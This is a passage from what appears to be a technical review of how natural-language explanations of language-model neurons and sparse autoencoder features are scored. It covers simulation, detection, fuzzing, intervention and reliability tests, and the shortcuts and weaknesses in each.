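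*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) allows each neuron several explanations because many neurons are polysemantic. GPT-4o first writes long descriptions of a neuron's top excerpts, then splits them into single conditions. An embedding model groups conditions with similar meanings, and the most central member represents each group. The last stage rewrites these representatives over up to five rounds. In each round, GPT-4o proposes eight new versions, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B simulator scores them by Pearson correlation, and the method keeps the best one.

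The team tested 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The neurons received 2.2 to 5.5 explanations on average. Rewriting raised the mean score in all twelve layers, by 0.05 to 0.10. In layer 5 of the Llama model, the mean score rose from 0.453 to 0.508.

Liu and colleagues interpret the gains as greater faithfulness to the neuron, but some of the gains may come from wording that happens to suit the simulator. The rewriting prompt contains earlier explanations and their scores but no excerpts, so GPT-4o has no new evidence about the neuron and can only try different wording. The same simulator is used to select explanations and to compute the final score, so a phrase that suits it will be selected whether or not it is more informative to a person. In one case, the original explanation was that a neuron fires on incomplete code snippets.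 The rewritten version was that standalone, unfinished code fragments lacking "complete syntax or contextual closure" activate the neuron most. This is longer and sounds more exact, but it may not change what a reader would predict. Scoring the final explanations with an unrelated simulator, as Oikarinen and Weng did for vision neurons, would help to show how much of the gain is real.

Another neuron shows why the choice of test excerpts still matters. According to a description produced by the method of Choi and colleagues, it fires on certain US cities, such as Corvallis and Rolla, often near a mention of a university. NeuronScope produced three explanations for it: the token "Rolla" anywhere, towns linked to notable institutions, and any populated place in the world, in any language. The last implies that the neuron fires on "Paris". If it doesn't, that explanation's score will drop only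 if the test set includes cities on which the neuron doesn't fire.

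## Tests that change the input or the model's internal state

Ordinary text rarely contains the cases that would prove an explanation wrong, such as a city name on which a supposed city neuron doesn't activate. Experimenters can write such cases themselves. They can also change a unit's activation while the model runs and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Huang, Geiger and colleagues used both methods in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* to retest the explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL.

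### New sentences for old explanations

The team randomly sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. In their observational mode, they read an explanation as the claim that the neuron fires on everything the explanation describes and on nothing else. For example, if the explanation is "years between 2000 and 2003", the neuron should fire on "2001" but not on "pizza".

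GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and wrote a sentence around each one. The team also searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those words fit the explanation. Precision is the share of words fitting the explanation on which the neuron fired, and recall is the share of words on which the neuron fired that fit the explanation. The explanations averaged 0.64 for precision, 0.50 for recall and 0.56 for F1. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.

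An explanation with errors this large can still get a high simulation score because the score is based on only five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is false, so its precision is 0.5. It can still get a perfect simulation score unless "2001" turns up in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

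Some of the real errors followed a pattern. One neuron, whose explanation was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", fired about as strongly on words like "major" and "enormous". A neuron for days of the week also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and tended not to fire on days that did not follow "on". Most firings that an explanation failed to cover had no clear connection to it, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons.

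Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between F1 and simulation score was −0.1. All 300 simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation, so this result doesn't show that simulation scores are useless. The retest was also stricter than OpenAI's claim for these explanations. Huang's team counted any activation above zero as firing, while OpenAI's claim concerned the strongest activations.

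More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". A reader can't tell whether the phrase includes pasta. A word-overlap metric would give credit for the phrase whenever the reference also contained it, regardless of how the neuron behaved. Testing the explanation on new sentences at least requires someone to decide what the phrase covers, and the team dropped sentences where this was unclear.

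### Features that miss their own kind of text

When a sentence written from a unit's description fails to activate the unit, the description may be wrong, or the unit may respond unreliably to the concept it represents. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, isolated the second cause by generating test passages without a description. GPT-4.1-mini read 15 passages that activate an SAE feature and wrote ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

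The team tested 2,061 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features with a standard interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Most well-scored features therefore respond reliably, but for those 82, even a good description would lead a reader to expect the feature to fire on many inputs where it doesn't.

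Poor writing by GPT-4.1-mini does not explain these failures. Human raters, who did not know where each passage came from, judged 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. The results apply mainly to simpler features because the team excluded features that were rare or needed more context than a short passage provides.

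In early trials, Tian and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1-mini an automatically written description of the feature. The passages it wrote were then less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, the team suggested that the descriptions were sometimes too general. If so, a description can mislead a model that already has good examples.

### Swapping activations between inputs

A neuron can fire on years without affecting the model's answers about years. The intervention mode of Huang and colleagues tests for this effect with tasks that GPT-2 XL gets right every time, such as completing "The year after 2000 is". The experimenters run the model on that prompt and record the neuron's activation. They then run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024. The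 score is the percentage of prompt pairs for which the output changes in the predicted way.

The team found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer like this, so they swapped groups. They chose six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, and built two tasks for each. For each concept, they ranked a layer's neurons by the scores of the GPT-4 explanations that mentioned that concept, then swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. On most tasks this did no better than swapping random neurons, and the only exception was numbers.

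Neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the concept's words did far better. In the first layer, the top 20% accounted for 80% of the causal effect. This ranking had an advantage because the team computed it on the test inputs. Still, the result shows that groups of neurons carry these concepts and that GPT-4's explanations were a poor guide to which ones.

### Scoring the text that a changed model writes

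Swapping requires a task with a known right answer, and most features have no such task. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) lets the model write freely instead. For each SAE feature, the paper uses 30 prompts, each cut off at the first token that activates the feature. The model continues each prompt by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature's activation raised. A second language model, the scorer, reads each passage followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and gives the probability that the explanation comes next.

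The intervention score is the average rise in the log of that probability:

S = average over prompts of [log p(z | text with the change) − log p(z | normal text)]

where z is the explanation. In an invented example, the scorer gives "reputation" a probability of 0.001 after the normal text and 0.008 after the changed text. That prompt contributes log 8, or about 2.1. The second term works like log p(d) in MILAN, so a stock phrase that is likely after any text gains nothing.

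A large enough change makes almost any feature look easy to explain, since the model then writes much the same thing whatever the prompt. Scores are therefore comparable only between changes of equal strength, which Paulo and colleagues define as

σ = average over prompts of D_KL(normal next-token probabilities ‖ changed next-token probabilities)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A search adjusts each feature's activation until σ is within about 10% of a chosen target.

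In tests on Gemma 2 9B, explanations of trained SAE features scored higher than explanations shuffled among features and explanations of features from an untrained, random SAE, so the scorer's guesswork is unlikely to have produced the results. One feature made the model write words about reputation, although no simple description fit the text that activated it.

In the layer the team examined most closely, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. But the team wrote different explanations for the two scores, using activating passages for fuzzing and, for intervention scoring, the tokens that the intervention made more likely. The negative correlation suggests that some features are easier to describe by their effects than by their triggers. It doesn't show that an accurate description of a feature's triggers tends to be wrong about its effects.

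### Why one reference cannot cover triggers and effects

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested both kinds of description on the same units. The input-centered descriptions came from the usual routine of summarizing top-activating passages. The output-centered ones came from two cheaper methods. VocabProj takes the feature's direction v and computes

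w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

where LayerNorm is a rescaling step and W_U is the matrix with which the model turns its final vector into a score for every token. GPT-4o mini then writes a description from the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. TokenChange raises the feature's activation on 32 random prompts and gives GPT-4o mini the tokens whose scores change most.

In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average than the other five. In the output test, the team raises the activation of the described feature and, separately, of two random features. GPT-4o mini then picks which of the three resulting sets of text fits the description, so random guessing is right a third of the time.

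Each kind of description did better on its own test, often by a wide margin (up to 15 to 30 percentage points). For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 85.6% of input-centered descriptions passed the input test, compared with 74.0% for TokenChange and 71.2% for VocabProj. The output test was harder, with pass rates reaching about 66% for features of the residual stream (the running vector that every layer takes as input and adds to) but only 45 to 50% for units in the MLP layers, where the neurons are. Descriptions that drew on all three methods did best overall, and on Gemma 2 2B they beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests.

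The input test is lenient because Gemini is instructed to write inactive sentences unrelated to the description. The description "Year 2000 and 2001" would pass for the neuron that fires only on "2000".

A blog post on the same work, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describes a feature that fires most on words such as "Election", "Inauguration" and "funeral". The feature promotes tokens such as "week", "day" and "year", as in "election year". The input-centered description is "References to political events and milestones", while the output-centered one is about units of time.

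If the first description is the reference, a similarity metric gives the second a low score, even though it correctly describes what the feature does. As in the month example, a better metric would not fix this. Neither would a longer reference that covered both the trigger and the effect, because a description of either one alone could get the same partial credit, and a developer who wanted to control the model's output would not know which to use. Two behavioral tests distinguish these descriptions.

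Such features are common. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two descriptions for 100 SAE features by hand, using only descriptions that had passed their tests. The descriptions matched for 41 features. For 23, each description covered a different part of the feature's role, as in the election example. For another 23, the output-centered description was more general. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation.

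Up to 29% of the features in some Gemma 2 SAEs were "dead", meaning that nothing in the standard dataset activated them, so they can't have a reference based on activating text. The team used the output-centered methods to create about 1,600 prompts for each of a sample of dead features. In the residual stream, 62% of the sampled features were activated by at least one prompt, compared with 9% in the MLP layers. Most successes came from a single promoted token placed after the start-of-text marker, so they are better evidence about the token lists than about the written descriptions.

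Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent called DAFI that describes a feature's triggers, its effects and the link between them. In their example, a feature fires on words about cats and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". DAFI's input score uses two sets of newly written prompts: prompts that the description covers and near misses that fall just outside it. The score combines the share of covered prompts that activate the feature with the share of near misses that don't, as F1 combines precision and recall. The near misses make the test less lenient than the earlier input test, since a prompt with "2001" would now count against the description "year 2000 and 2001". The output score is the share of the total increase in token scores that the description accounts for, minus a penalty for tokens that the description wrongly implies the feature promotes.

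On 100 features, DAFI had an input score of 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent, and an output score of 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. Some of this lead comes from DAFI revising its descriptions for up to ten rounds with these same scores as feedback, while TokenChange gets one attempt. Among features for which DAFI had reliable descriptions of both triggers and effects, the two differed in meaning for 70.7%.

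### FADE's four measures

*FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) scores each description in four ways, so a failure on one gives a clue to what is wrong.

- Clarity tests whether a language model can use the description to write text that activates the unit. It equals |2 × AUC − 1|, where AUC compares newly written texts with random ones, as *CoSy* did with pictures.
- Responsiveness applies the same formula to existing text. A language model rates passages from 0 to 2 for how clearly they express the described concept, and the score compares passages rated 2 with those rated 0.
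- Purity uses the same ratings, but measures how free the unit's strong activations are of unrelated passages. It averages precision over all possible activation thresholds.
- Faithfulness tests the unit's effect. The experimenters multiply its activation by various factors and count how often the model's continuations express the concept.

The formula for faithfulness is

faithfulness = max(R_best − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

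where R_best is the highest share of continuations about the concept at any factor, and R₀ is the share when the unit's activation is set to zero. If 2% of continuations are about the concept at zero and 20% at the best factor, faithfulness is 0.18 / 0.98, or about 0.18.

One SAE feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt" but had the description "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the passages that activated the feature contained the word, but clarity was low because new sentences about belts did not activate it. Simulation on top-activating and random excerpts would probably miss this error, as it missed "2001".

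Puri and colleagues tested this suspicion about simulation on the Llama-3.1 neuron descriptions from Choi and colleagues. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and their purity was worse. A description could therefore get a high simulation score while covering only one of a neuron's several meanings.

The table compares four ways of describing SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. TF-IDF picks out words that are unusually frequent in the activating passages. The unembedding method, like VocabProj, uses the tokens the feature promotes.

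| Source of the description | Faithfulness | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues' own method | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| TF-IDF | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Unembedding | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The team's own method led on three measures, but they had used FADE to improve its prompts. The unembedding method had the best faithfulness and the worst clarity and responsiveness, which agrees with the results of Gur-Arieh's team. Faithfulness was low everywhere, at 0.13 to 0.17 in a comparison of SAEs of different sizes and 0.01 to 0.03 for neurons in the same model. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes features in a structured language instead of free text, adopted the four measures.

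### Interpretability scores and steering

Developers often want explanations so they can steer a model, which means raising a feature's activation to make the model write about a certain topic or behave in a certain way. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with better interpretability scores are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. The interpretability score measured how accurately a language model could predict which passages activate a feature from its own description of that feature. For steering, a judge model rated the output from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which were whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any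 rating is zero.

Across the 90 SAEs, Kendall's tau between the two scores was 0.30. If there are no ties, this means the SAE with the better interpretability score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The association was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and disappeared among the least sparse.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence about its next token. This improved steering by 53% over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation between interpretability and steering performance fell to about zero and was sometimes negative. Interpretability scores are therefore a weak basis for choosing features to steer with, and may not help at all in choosing among the most effective ones.

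These figures compare whole SAEs, each represented by 100 features, so they don't show whether a better description of a given feature makes it easier to steer with. The interpretability score also tests only what activates a feature, so a feature like the one for elections could score perfectly and still steer the model toward words about time.

### Unnatural states and small effects

Raising a feature's activation far above its usual range can put the model in a state that no real input produces, and its behavior there may have little to do with the feature's normal role. Gur-Arieh's team repeated their output test on 800 features with stronger changes. The results were similar, but the text became more degenerate, so they kept the weaker setting. FADE's faithfulness measure is more exposed to this problem because it takes the best result at any factor and doesn't check that the text makes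 sense, so repeated words on the right topic could score well.

Controlling the strength of the change, as Paulo's team did, solves only part of the problem. Their method equalizes the effect on the output, so a feature with little influence needs a larger change to reach the same target and may end up in a more unnatural state. Swapping activations avoids extreme values because the neuron had that activation on another input. But the rest of the network is still processing the original input, and the combination may never occur naturally.

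Conversely, a unit may have almost no effect by itself even though its description is right. If a model spreads the concept of a year over hundreds of neurons, changing one of them will leave the answer the same, but "fires on years" can still accurately describe when that neuron is active. A failed swap is evidence against the stronger claim that the model relies on this neuron to handle years, but only for the tasks tested, as Huang's team acknowledged. FADE's measure can also miss a real effect because it registers only increases in the concept, and some neurons suppress their concept.

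Intervention scores also depend on where the unit is in the network. In the early layers of Gemma 2 9B, scores were low for nearly all features, probably because many later layers lie between those features and the output. A low score in an early layer is therefore weak evidence against any particular description.

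## Detection and fuzzing scores for sparse autoencoder features

Simulation requires predicting a number for every token, which takes a lot of compute when an SAE has millions of features. Paulo and colleagues, in the same paper that introduced intervention scoring, replaced those numbers with yes-or-no predictions. They reasoned that an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so the main thing to predict is whether it fires at all. A predictor that gave the feature's average active value wherever it expected firing, and zero elsewhere, would capture most of the variation. On this view, a good explanation lets a reader sort activating text from non-activating text.

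### Sorting passages and checking marks

In detection, a language model called the scorer reads an explanation of a feature and five short passages, then answers 1 for each passage that should activate the feature and 0 for each that should not. The prompt includes a worked example with an explanation about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The correct answer is 1 for a passage that mentions "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" and 0 for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

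In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether those words fit the explanation. In the Gronkowski passage, "tight end" is marked, so the answer is 1. Another passage is about offensive line coaches, but the marked words are "about" and "men", so the answer is 0 even though the topic is right. Detection can't test for this kind of error.

Paulo's team usually tested each feature on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. Guessing gives a score of about 0.5, and random explanations had a median of 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing. In one typical setting, real explanations had medians of 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing.

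The table shows each score's estimated cost at 100 passages per feature and its Spearman correlations with simulation (over 800 explanations) and with human ratings (over 81).

| Score | Cost for 100,000 features | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding similarity | $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
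| Simulation | $3,600 | – | 0.60 |

Simulation costs five to six times as much as the other two language-model scores because it has to cover every token of every passage. The $3,600 estimate also assumes access to the simulator's token probabilities, which commercial models often don't provide. Without them, the simulator has to write out its predictions one token at a time, which costs about $18,700.

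Fuzzing agrees with simulation more closely than detection does because fuzzing and simulation both depend on finding the right token. One feature's explanation, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 for fuzzing and 0.43 for detection. The scorer recognized a marked "is" as the right kind of word, but could not use the explanation to predict which sentences would activate the feature, since nearly every sentence has such a verb. The explanation of another feature, for web addresses containing a query, scored 0.97 for fuzzing and 0.19 for simulation. Fuzzing only required the scorer to recognize a marked address, while simulation required it to predict which parts would activate the feature.

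Embedding similarity in this table checks whether an explanation's embedding is closer to the embeddings of activating test passages than to those of the other test passages. It doesn't use a reference description. It tends to give higher scores when the explanation and the activating passages share a topic. One feature fired on "plus" in phrases such as "Plus interviews", and its explanation was about logical operators and conjunctions. The simulator identified the right word and scored 0.73, but embedding similarity scored only 0.43 because the passages had little in common with the explanation's wording. For a feature whose passages mostly mentioned motion, simulation scored 0.04 and embedding similarity scored 0.74.

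An awkward description can score higher on detection and fuzzing than an elegant one. For one feature, an explanation written from the top-activating passages described "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or protects. It scored 0.80 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection. An explanation written from passages across the whole activation range added cushions, "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and scored 0.95 for fuzzing and 0.93 for detection. But a wider sample can also produce a worse explanation. For a feature about food, the explanation from the top passages was clear and scored 0.89 on both tests, while the one from the wider sample was a vague description about prepositions and articles that scored close to chance.

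Like simulation on random excerpts, these scores rarely reveal that a description is too broad. If a feature fires on one passage in 1,000 and its explanation matches two, a sample of 100 random non-activating passages has only about a 10% chance of including one that exposes the error. Paulo and colleagues recognized this problem and suggested taking some of the non-activating passages from those that activate a similar feature. They cite work showing that many explanations can't distinguish a feature from its close neighbors.

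### SAEBench and the meaning of 0.75

Researchers often average these scores over many features to compare one SAE with another. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) applied eight measures, including a detection score, to more than 200 SAEs. For each sampled feature, a language model writes a description from activating passages, then uses it to predict which of a set of new passages activate the feature. The set includes passages that activate the feature at various strengths and random passages. The SAE's interpretability score is the accuracy of these predictions. Karvonen and colleagues note that such scores often fail to distinguish between SAE designs, which is one reason they added other tests, such as whether switching off a few features removes a particular concept.

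Other papers use the scores on a smaller scale. *Group-SAE* (2024) compared its SAEs with ordinary ones on 64 features each. Gemini 2.0 Flash both wrote and scored the explanations. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reported median scores of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing and concluded that most of its explanations were faithful.

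That conclusion is too strong. On a balanced test, an explanation that covers half of a feature's activating passages and none of the non-activating ones scores (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. A median of 0.75 is well above the 0.51 for random explanations, so the typical explanation does contain information about its feature, but it could still miss half of what the feature responds to.

### Scoring the same feature again

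A score that describes a feature should stay about the same when researchers repeat the measurement with different text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tested this on SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The experiments changed one thing at a time:

- the collection of text (general web pages from two sources, Wikipedia or computer code)
- the random draw of ten passages from a feature's 100 most activating ones (five draws)
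- the model that wrote the explanation (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the explanation (the original and three paraphrases).

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how repeatable a score is:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Variance between features measures how much typical scores differ from one feature to another, and variance within features measures how much a single feature's score changes across conditions. If these are 0.04 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variance in scores comes from differences between features. When the ICC is near 0, knowing a feature's score in one condition barely helps predict its score in another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. By the usual convention, values under 0.5 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are good.

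In each table cell, the first number is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B. The last two columns show how similar a feature's explanations were across the conditions.

| What changed | ICC, simulation | ICC, detection | ICC, fuzzing | Embedding cosine | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.84 / 0.83 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.87 / 0.86 |
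| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.92 / 0.92 |

Simulation and detection scores stay fairly stable when only the wording of an explanation changes. This is an advantage over word-overlap metrics, which penalize paraphrases. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which might have made the scores look more stable. When GPT-4o mini instead wrote the paraphrases for Pythia-160M, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was still 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection.

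Changing the passages hurt reliability much more. A low ICC across collections of text can reflect real differences in content, because a feature for legal language may have little to respond to in computer code. But the scores were also unreliable between the two collections of general web text. Random draws from the same collection have no such systematic difference in content, yet for simulation, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as often as two random lists would.

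This instability did not show up in the average scores. Pythia-160M's mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across the four collections of text. The choice of SAE design explained at most about 15% of the variation in any score, and the pipeline choices together explained more. A small difference between two papers' average scores is therefore weak evidence that one SAE is better than the other.

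Some of the instability may be specific to these experiments. Mean simulation scores on Pythia-160M ranged from −0.12 on one draw to 0.52 on another, and the five draws had the same order of mean scores on Apertus-8B. Random noise in individual features would mostly cancel out over more than 150 features, so something probably affected whole draws at once. Such a shift lowers the ICC without changing which features score highest, but the top-ten lists overlapped poorly, so the rankings were unstable too. The simulation prompt printed in the paper also specifies one number per text, whereas OpenAI's method predicts an activation for every token.

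The fuzzing result also needs caution, because mean fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, barely above chance and far below the medians that Paulo and colleagues reported. When nearly every feature scores close to chance, there are few real differences between features, so the ICC will be low however the explanation is worded. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* concludes that fuzzing responds to surface wording, but its results show only that this version of fuzzing is unreliable, not that a version with a stronger signal would be.

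### Near-identical explanations with different scores

For one Pythia-160M feature, all five draws produced almost the same explanation, which was about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The explanations' average cosine similarity was 0.964 and their BERTScore was 0.944. Their simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while their detection score was 0.65 on every draw. The explanations differed too little to account for the range in simulation scores, so the test passages are the likely cause.

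*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* therefore concludes that researchers can't use the similarity between explanations as a quick check on whether scores are stable. That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't show whether reference matching works, because the experiment compared explanations only with one another and not with a correct description. For the algebra feature, a similarity metric would rightly have given all five explanations nearly the same score, and simulation was the method that failed. But the metric would have been just as consistent if all five explanations had been wrong.

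Another example from the same paper is stronger evidence against similarity metrics. An Apertus-8B feature had four explanations, one for each collection of text. They described titles and headings, the end of a phrase, passive constructions and assembly-language comments. These have no obvious concept in common, but their average cosine similarity was 0.814 and their BERTScore was 0.836, close to the averages for all features across collections. So explanations that seem unrelated can score above 0.8 on both metrics. A paper that reports a similarity of 0.85 to a reference also needs to report how unrelated explanations would score.

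### Rules that never read the explanation

A high detection or fuzzing score normally counts as evidence that the explanation helped the scorer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tests how well simple rules do on the same items using neither the explanation nor the words of the passage.

Chen took the results of 1,001 past fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia, covering 500 random features from an SAE for GPT-2 small. Each activating example is 17 tokens long, and Neuronpedia cuts it so that the strongest activation is on the ninth token, the middle one. That token is therefore almost always marked. In non-activating examples, the software places the marks by a fixed random procedure that almost never picks the middle token. Chen's rule answers "yes" if the ninth token is marked and "no" otherwise.

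The rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that had read the explanations averaged 0.838, with 0.864 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.812 for Llama 3.1 70B.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. The marks on activating examples follow from the stored activations, but their positions on non-activating examples depend on the version. In an analysis added after the main results, Chen assumed that those positions were completely random, and the rule's accuracy fell to 0.880. The rule then beat the language models on 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance.

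A rule that only counts marks avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on where the marks are. Non-activating examples had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9, so the count often reveals which kind an example is. This rule scored 0.969. On 27 newer runs for Gemma 2 2B, which use longer passages where the strongest activation can be at any position, the middle-token rule scored only 0.552, but counting marks still scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. Delphi, the software that Paulo's team released, has a different flaw. In the version Chen tested, every non-activating example has a mark at the same position, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978.

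SAEBench is not open to these particular rules. It also centers its passages, but it uses detection, so there are no marks to read.

These results don't prove that the language models took the shortcuts. Only 16 stored items per scorer could distinguish the middle-token rule from the correct answer, and the models rarely followed the rule on these. When Paulo and colleagues tested random explanations, the median fuzzing score was 0.51. This is also reassuring, because a scorer that relied on the marks alone would have done well with any explanation. A scorer could still use the marks to settle doubtful cases when the explanation roughly fits. Chen found that the language models were somewhat more accurate on features where counting marks worked better, with correlations of about 0.3. This could mean that the models used the count, or that both methods do better on features that fire sharply.

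A scorer trained on such data may be more likely to learn the shortcut. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages to predict which tokens would activate a feature. Its predictions on new features had a correlation of 0.526 with the real activations. The same model trained without explanations reached 0.438, which is 83% as high. The correlation for the version trained with explanations fell to 0.193 on passages without the centering. This is good evidence for the earlier worry that a trained simulator can learn what units tend to do instead of learning to read explanations.

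### Between passages and within them

OpenAI's simulation data contain a different clue, which is that each neuron's file lists the five top-activating passages first. Chen tried a rule that predicts 1 on every token of those five passages and 0 everywhere else. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, the rule's predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. The rule did better than GPT-4 on 287 of the neurons. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so it can't have used this clue, but the result shows how high a method can score on simulation by knowing only which passages are active.

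A simulator can earn its score by predicting which passages are more active overall, or by predicting which tokens within a passage are more active. Chen separates these two parts with the formula

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

Here r is the simulation score, and r_b is the correlation between the passages' average real and predicted activations. The correlation r_w is computed across tokens, after subtracting each passage's average real activation from its real activations and its average predicted activation from its predictions. η² is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. The first half of the formula is the within-passage part of the score, and the second is the between-passage part.

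A predictor that gives every token in an excerpt the same value has η̂ = 1, so the first half is zero and the score can't exceed η. The invented unit used earlier to show the weakness of mixed test sets has activations of 8 and 4 in its top excerpts and 0 in random text. Its total variance is 11, of which 9 lies between excerpts, so η = √(9/11) ≈ 0.90, which explains the simulator's score of 0.90.

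In OpenAI's data, η averaged 0.288, so a predictor that knew only each passage's exact average activation would outscore GPT-4. GPT-4 did predict some of the variation within passages, with an average r_w of 0.143. Chen then tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, on the same neurons and explanations. Jev scored 0.197, which was 0.037 higher than GPT-4. Differences between passages accounted for 0.027 of that lead, and differences within passages accounted for 0.010. By rank correlation, Jev did not outscore GPT-4.

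### Passages without the clues

Chen removed the position clue by cutting new 64-token passages from ordinary web text so that the strongest activation could be anywhere. Each of 49 GPT-2 small features usually had five activating and five random passages. A rule that always predicts activity on the middle token scored 0.003 on these passages, compared with 0.732 on Neuronpedia's centered passages. Always predicting the best single position, chosen with knowledge of the answers, scored 0.015.

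On these passages, Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations. Of that, 0.285 came from differences within passages. When Chen shuffled the explanations so that each feature got another feature's explanation, the score fell to 0.013. These results are much stronger evidence that the explanations helped than a higher score on the original data would be, because Chen had ruled out the position clue and the shuffled explanations were the same kind of text as the real ones.

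Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using OpenAI's original method, also relied on the explanations, scoring 0.194 with the real ones and 0.019 with shuffled ones. But it did no better than a rule that used the true activations to pick the best position for each feature. Access to the true activations gives that rule an unrealistic advantage, and with only ten passages per feature, it can score 0.171 by fitting noise.

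The clues raised scores more clearly than they changed rankings. Jev's average fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages to 0.331 on the new ones, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. The passages also differed in length and in how many were activating, so Chen can't attribute the whole drop to the centering. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.732, and a test planned in advance did not show that the clue had reordered the features. That test covered one scorer and one SAE, and in trials on synthetic rankings it mostly failed to detect a reordering unless the clue had more weight than the real signal. Published rankings may be right, but this result is not strong evidence that they are.

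### Features of networks that have learned nothing

A high score may not mean what researchers want it to mean, even when the scorer reads the explanation. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies of those models with random weights. One version of the copies kept the learned token embeddings, and the others kept nothing the models had learned. Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored 100 features from each SAE.

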